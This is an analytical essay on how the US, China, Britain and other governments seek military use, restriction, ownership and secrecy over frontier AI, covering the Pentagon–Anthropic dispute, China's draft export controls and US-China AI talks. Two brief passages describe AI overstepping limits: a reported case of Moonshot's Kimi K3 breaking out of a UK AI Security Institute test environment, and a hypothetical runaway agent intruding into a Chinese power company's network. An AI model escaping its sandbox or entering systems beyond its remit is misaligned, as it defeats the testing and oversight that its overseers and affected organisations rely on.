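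How a model is trained may matter most for a superintelligence. If the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of how it trained a model, deleting a clause from the contract isn't enough to give the armed forces complete freedom of use. They would need a model that had never learned to refuse them, so they would want some say over its training. A developer hoping for military contracts might start training its models with that in mind before anyone asked.

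On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

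### Leaving Claude, and keeping Mythos

The Pentagon took most of the year to stop using Claude. The Air Force ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products in July, then relaxed the order in August. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the software that helps commanders combine intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier.

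Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on any single model, because the leading developer changes so often. He also said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the department could replace Claude within months. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a personal Claude account at home equalled four hours on government systems. Most of that gap came from the government's software, which did not let the official build AI agents or connect the model to email.

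Meanwhile the NSA kept using Mythos under exceptions. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also made Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Public-sector cybersecurity teams can apply to use it there, including for work covered by arms export rules. Some organisations in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how many were serious or how many had been fixed. Booz Allen, a defence contractor in the pilot, said one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

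By early December 2026, the Pentagon still excluded Anthropic, but the wider ban was not in force and other parts of the government could buy the company's strongest model.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that defence officials want to use powerful AI without conditions, but weaker evidence that they want exclusive access to it. The Pentagon's main penalty was to stop its own forces from using Claude. It never asked Anthropic to stop selling the model to the public or to foreigners, and it did not try to buy the company.

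That penalty made sense only because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Suppose Claude was worth 100 to the department and the best alternative was worth 90. By dropping Claude, the department would lose 10, which it might accept to discourage other developers from refusing. If the best alternative was worth only 20, it would lose 80, and forcing Anthropic to cooperate would look much more attractive. The exceptions for Mythos fit this pattern, since the NSA had nothing quite like it. The department would lose even more by dropping a superintelligence well ahead of its rivals, so Hegseth's unused threat to compel Anthropic is probably a better guide to that case than the exclusion he chose. Participants in the 2025 forecasting workshop had thought legal compulsion very unlikely, but within a year a defence secretary had threatened something close to it.

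### Shares in AI companies

A government can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Congress had already funded. Trump said that the country had paid nothing for the shares and that he would make such deals all day long. Talks about government stakes in AI companies followed in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed public stakes of 50%.

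The motives behind these ideas seem more economic than military. Trump described Intel as a bargain for taxpayers, although his officials also wanted advanced chips made in America. Sanders had earlier called for a tax on automation and a 32-hour working week so that workers would share in the gains from AI. Someone who expected a superintelligence to make its owners immensely rich could favour a public stake without caring who used it in war.

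The terms of a stake show what the government wants from it. The Intel deal gave the government no board seat and committed it to vote with the directors on most matters, which suits an investor who wants the price to rise. In 2025 the government also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share that lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A defence ministry would find a golden share in an AI developer much more useful, because it could veto who buys a model or where the weights go without owning half the company.

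Owning a large stake in a developer might discourage a government from restricting it. If an export ban cut the value of a trillion-dollar developer by 5%, a government with half the shares would lose $25 billion on paper, while one with no shares would lose only some tax. The European officials in RAND's exercise faced a similar conflict when the company they had funded became a threat.

Developers have said more about control over use than about ownership. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but that it might make sense for governments to build and own their own computing infrastructure. That would add a public project alongside the private ones without taking any of them over. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies also need firm limits on how they use AI against their own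 people. Limits set by a developer would mean little if the state owned the developer, so his position is hard to reconcile with nationalisation without strong laws to replace those limits.

### The accord and the task forces

On 29 September, four days after the Washington court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force. Crowell & Moring list its four commitments: controls to detect dangerous behaviour during a model's training or use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to write these steps into law.

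Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The other members are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to coordinate federal policy so that America keeps its lead, and to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027.

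The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. The task force, which will work with Clayton, has mostly named as its targets people who might steal or misuse the technology, so it looks more like protection for developers than control over them. But its remit also covers fraud by companies, and a prosecutor could use that against a developer that misled the public.

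| Measure | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Keeps its products out of Pentagon contracts | Binding on contractors when the Pentagon tells them to comply |
| Accord | Commits six companies to controls and audits | None of its own |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and writes a report | No announced powers over companies |
| Justice Department task force | Pursues people who steal or misuse AI | Existing law |

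The accord became slightly more specific on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January and to aim for their board committees to meet by the same date. A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president but would not break the law. However, regulators could punish it if it falsely told customers or investors that it had complied. A promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to slow development.

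The arrangement, which Trump called self-policing, appears to count against the prediction that security officials would restrict AI. A government that believed a decisive weapon was close would be unlikely to let its developers hire their own inspectors. Defenders can reply that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change their controls faster than Congress can change a law. President Biden also relied on voluntary commitments in 2023, when models were much weaker.

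Critics can point out that Trump chose an intelligence chief, Clayton, to lead the body and gave another seat to the official who wrote the case against Anthropic. Representative Trahan had objected that the testing framework buried oversight inside the national security apparatus, and her objection applies at least as well to this body. People who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much secrecy could both dislike the arrangement.

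Clayton's position as an intelligence chief is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems. He is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their brief covers growth and public trust as much as intelligence. For now, the arrangement is modest evidence against the prediction at home and little evidence of how the government would treat foreigners. If the February report included a request for power to block a release or inspect a laboratory, the choice of an intelligence chief would look more significant.

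### Courts, Congress, money and staff

The lawsuits limited the government's power over Anthropic but did not remove it. Lin's rulings stopped a boycott that could have crippled the company, but the Washington court showed that judges may defer to the Pentagon during a war, and officials would very likely describe the arrival of a superintelligence as an emergency. Lin blocked the ban within a month but did not reach a final judgment until August. If a laboratory's lead grew as quickly as in Bostrom's fast case, officials could get what they wanted before a final ruling.

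Democrats won new majorities in the November elections, so Congress is likely to be less friendly to Trump. They can question officials, demand documents and refuse money for a programme they dislike. They can't easily pass a law against the president's wishes, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, would make some of the accord's ideas compulsory, including outside evaluation of models. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Such a law would move the argument about red lines from contracts to a public vote in Congress, and would limit the armed forces as well as the companies.

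Private funding made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times as much. The government could still hurt Anthropic through its other customers. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might have given in within days.

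A government could seize an AI laboratory's computers more easily than its staff. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their own employers stood to gain from its exclusion. If officials took over a laboratory against its researchers' wishes, many could resign, leaving the government with a model that few people knew how to improve. The risk of resignations offers less protection as AI does more of the research. A state that controlled a system able to design its own successor could manage with far fewer willing experts, and it might not need investors' money for long either.

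## What China and other governments have done

The American record could reflect one president's preferences and his officials' quarrel with one company. If a one-party state and several elected governments also wanted frontier models for their armed forces and limited who else could have them, a common cause such as military value would be more likely. But governments copy one another, which weakens this evidence. China's draft export rules use the same computing threshold that President Biden used in 2023, and the Chinese commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. China may also have restricted its technology because the United States did so first. The security dilemma predicts such a response, but that response would not show that China would have acted alone.

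### What the Chinese armed forces want to buy

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three stages: mechanisation (advanced machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI). It is now working on the last two. Its doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by striking communications, sensors and command systems, and AI is supposed to help find the weak points.

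In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, generate deepfakes or predict social unrest. Many were for software that helps commanders make decisions. Most armed forces want such software, but the PLA also wants it because it doubts the judgement of its own officers.

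Some later requests name particular language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe two units that wanted DeepSeek models, one to translate documents and analyse flight paths and the other to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". A PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. The United States does not allow companies to sell these chips to China without a licence.

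DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a PLA unit can download them and run them on its own computers. It doesn't have to negotiate over permitted uses, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But the Indian or American armed forces can download the same weights, so the model itself gives China no exclusive advantage. Any advantage would have to come from secret data, further training or better use.

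The requests show what units wanted, not what they received or used. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. None is for a major weapon, and classified purchases are not included. The documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check them. McFaul and Bresnick use their examples to argue for tighter American chip controls, which gives them a reason to choose striking ones.

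Contract awards are better evidence of spending. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, 78% of which won only one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading recipients. The PLA is therefore trying out many civilian suppliers but depends heavily on organisations the state already controls.

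This is strong evidence that the Chinese armed forces want to weaponise current AI, and their aims closely resemble the Pentagon's. It does not show that they expect a superintelligence or have a programme to build one.

### Limits on people and company sales

Export rules on files don't stop engineers from taking their knowledge abroad. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms, but applying them to private companies was new. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank.

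In September Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The two reports are detailed and consistent, but both come from Bloomberg, so the second adds little independent confirmation of the first. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and neither report establishes how many people the limits affect.

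A broader power is better documented, because it appears in published rules. Since 15 September the government has been able to stop citizens from leaving China if they break rules on technology exports or endanger "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who says outsiders will learn how officials interpret these terms only from cases. The rules do not single out AI researchers, so they don't confirm Bloomberg's account.

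The government has also stopped a company from leaving Chinese control. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Beijing investigated the deal, and the Financial Times reported that officials barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. Beijing then ordered Meta to undo the deal. Manus was not known for training frontier models, so Chinese officials seem to have been protecting staff and know-how far less important than a superintelligence would be.

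### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or restricted. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements. The bans would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking defence or core government systems, and AI agents for use in such systems. AI that only helps to find software flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders need it too.

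A large model's weights, source code and design would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

1. Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test in October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the threshold. Four models had enough parameters to meet the second test, but a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is harder to avoid, and it won't go out of date because there will always be a top ten. But the draft names no official ranking, and a model might qualify by scoring well on a single measure, so officials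 would have a lot of discretion.

Much depends on how a foreign customer would get the model.

| Route | Treatment of a covered model under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using it through an app or an online service | Not controlled |
| Using a copy that its Chinese developer runs on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Receiving the weights under a private contract | Needs a licence |
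| Downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |
| Buying the company that owns the technology | Must be registered now, and would probably need a licence later |

Most of the Chinese rules protect what foreigners could copy or learn from, but would let them keep using the models as customers. The American ban on Fable 5, by contrast, denied foreigners use of the model's capabilities.

Chinese officials give security reasons for the controls. In *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, a ministry spokesperson warns that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure and says that AI must remain under human control. But the same proposal covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, and a better method of slicing silicon has little apparent military value. The Straits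 Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. Economic advantage and bargaining power are therefore probably part of the motive.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the consultation ended. A duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it also covers exports already under way on that date. Registration lets officials see who is exporting what before they decide which exports to stop.

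### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Chinese developers publish most of the world's strongest downloadable models. A government determined to restrict advanced AI would be expected to prevent this, and there are several possible reasons why China has not.

One explanation for why Chinese companies publish their model weights is commercial. They entered the market behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and free weights brought them users, trust and outside improvements at the cost of some revenue. If companies make these decisions themselves, their choices should differ even under the same government. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that by mid-2026 the best models from Alibaba and ByteDance were closed, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing theirs.

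American sanctions may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models openly. June Yoon of the Financial Times argued in early 2025 that open release let developers around the world train and improve Chinese models on their own hardware, which made China's shortage of advanced chips less of an obstacle (*Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*). If the shortage ended and the companies then closed their models, that would suggest sanctions were an important part of the reason for their openness.

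The government also benefits diplomatically. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes it as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, and adds that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it. But the wave of open releases began about 18 months before this organisation existed, so Beijing seems to have adopted a strategy that its companies started.

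All three explanations are compatible with later restriction. A country gives up little by publishing a model when its main rival already has a better one. By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers had narrowed that gap, and officials began to show more concern. In July, before the October draft, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

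The draft does not ban open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work once a company has registered. Registration and licensing would still give officials notice of a release and a procedure they could later make stricter. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open AI models, but is not doing so (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*). The proposal could increase openness for a while because, as ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

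By November some developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without its weights. They link these changes to the draft. The timing fits, but the draft can't explain all of the developers' caution, because Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed by April, and in August Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned affected organisations about flaws before publishing the model. The companies may also have worried about misuse. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

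China's openness is good evidence that a government can treat AI as important and still share it, but much weaker evidence that China would share a superintelligence. If Beijing let a company publish a model that was clearly ahead of every American one, especially at hacking, that would count heavily against the prediction.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models with the agreement of their developers, since British law does not require developers to take part. The institute is part of the science ministry but has had close ties to the intelligence services from the start. The head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

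This looks like securitisation, but the institute still publishes results on American frontier models, something its American counterpart no longer does. It has also tested Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of one of the institute's test environments, though the model did not try to breach other companies' websites.

Britain may publish more test results because it has less to hide. Its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an American owner, so a published score rarely reveals a British lead. Testing and publishing also give Britain some influence over a technology it mostly buys from others. If a British-owned company built the strongest model, British officials might become as secretive as the Americans.

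Outsiders don't know how much the institute withholds or shares only with GCHQ. Its published results therefore show that a body close to intelligence services can be somewhat open, but they don't show that Britain hides little. Its access also depends on American goodwill, as the reported White House request to delay British testing in September suggests.

Britain also wants to use AI for military purposes. In 2025 its government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A rule requiring companies to publish safety results would not hinder that programme.

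### States without a leading developer

India, France and the Gulf states have no frontier model of their own to restrict, and mainly worry that someone else will restrict their access to one. When Washington barred foreigners from Fable in June, a French hospital or an Indian bank that depended on the model would have lost it at once, through no fault of its own.

Such an episode can change a budget. Suppose a domestic model would be worth 60 to a country in a year when it had no access to a better foreign one, and nothing in other years. If officials put the chance of being cut off for a year at 5%, the domestic model is worth 3 a year as insurance. At 30%, it is worth 18. The June ban lasted only 18 days, so it did little direct harm, but it gave officials a reason to raise their estimate.

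India has subsidised computing power for its researchers and start-ups since 2024 and chosen companies such as Sarvam AI to build domestic models. The European Union plans to help pay for very large computing centres. Public money matters more in these places than in America because fewer private investors will risk the billions of dollars a frontier model costs.

Some governments own stakes in AI companies. The French state investment bank Bpifrance owns part of Mistral, the leading French developer. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. The French stake is more likely to reflect industrial policy than a wish to restrict Mistral, since France can already block foreign purchases of sensitive technology companies without owning them. A stake in OpenAI might earn the Gulf a good return, but it would not protect it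 from an American export order.

Domestic models don't always bring independence. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched as Japan's largest model with support from a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can recall weights that are already on Japanese computers, so they are safer to rely on than an American service, but China could withhold the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same uncertainty for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen. The Gulf's planned data centres also depend on a foreign government, because they need American chips, which require American licences.

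As with GPS, American restrictions may encourage other states to build their own systems, which would make it harder for any one government to keep a superintelligence to itself.

European governments expect to use AI for defence. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024. The European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest civilian laws on AI, restricts companies and the police but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

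### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American announcement, which followed President Xi's visit to Washington. The governments could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

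Both sides expected the next exchange by the end of November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He did not say that a session had taken place, and there is no clear public evidence that one had by early December.

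Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested an AI agent breaking into foreign computers as one likely trigger. If a runaway American agent entered a Chinese power company's network, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack, but it would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of its agent and perhaps how the agent got in.

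Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be about the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits, and Trump does not want to share America's advantage.

The talks are good evidence that rivals can see a shared danger, as players in RAND's exercises did when they asked for a back channel to Beijing. The talks are not evidence of restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. The trust dilemma would have a better outcome only if each government could check what the other was building, which an incident channel doesn't allow.

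### The record by government

The table covers current AI systems, and its last column rates the public evidence for each row.

| Government | Military use | Restriction | Secrecy | Ownership | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial frontier models on classified networks; reported use in operations | 18-day ban on foreign access to two models; voluntary testing before release | Classified benchmark; unpublished testing rules | Private developers; state stake in the chipmaker Intel | Strong for orders and court records, weaker for operations |
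| China | Many requests for AI tools, some naming DeepSeek or Alibaba models | Export registration in force; licences and bans proposed; reported travel approvals | High for military use; many model weights public | Mostly private model developers; state bodies lead military contracts | Strong for published rules, moderate for procurement, weaker for travel approvals |
| United Kingdom | Targeting network planned | Little on frontier models | Some test results public; intelligence work secret | Main laboratory has an American owner | Strong for published tests, weak for intelligence use |
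| France and the EU | French defence AI agency | Civilian AI law that exempts military systems | Little known about military systems | French state bank owns part of Mistral | Strong for law and ownership, weak for military use |
| Gulf states | Little public information | Mostly subject to American chip controls | High | State funds own or invest in developers | Moderate for ownership, weak for the rest |
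| India | Little public information on frontier models | No comparable limits on frontier models known | Unclear | Public subsidies for private developers | Moderate for subsidies, weak for military use |
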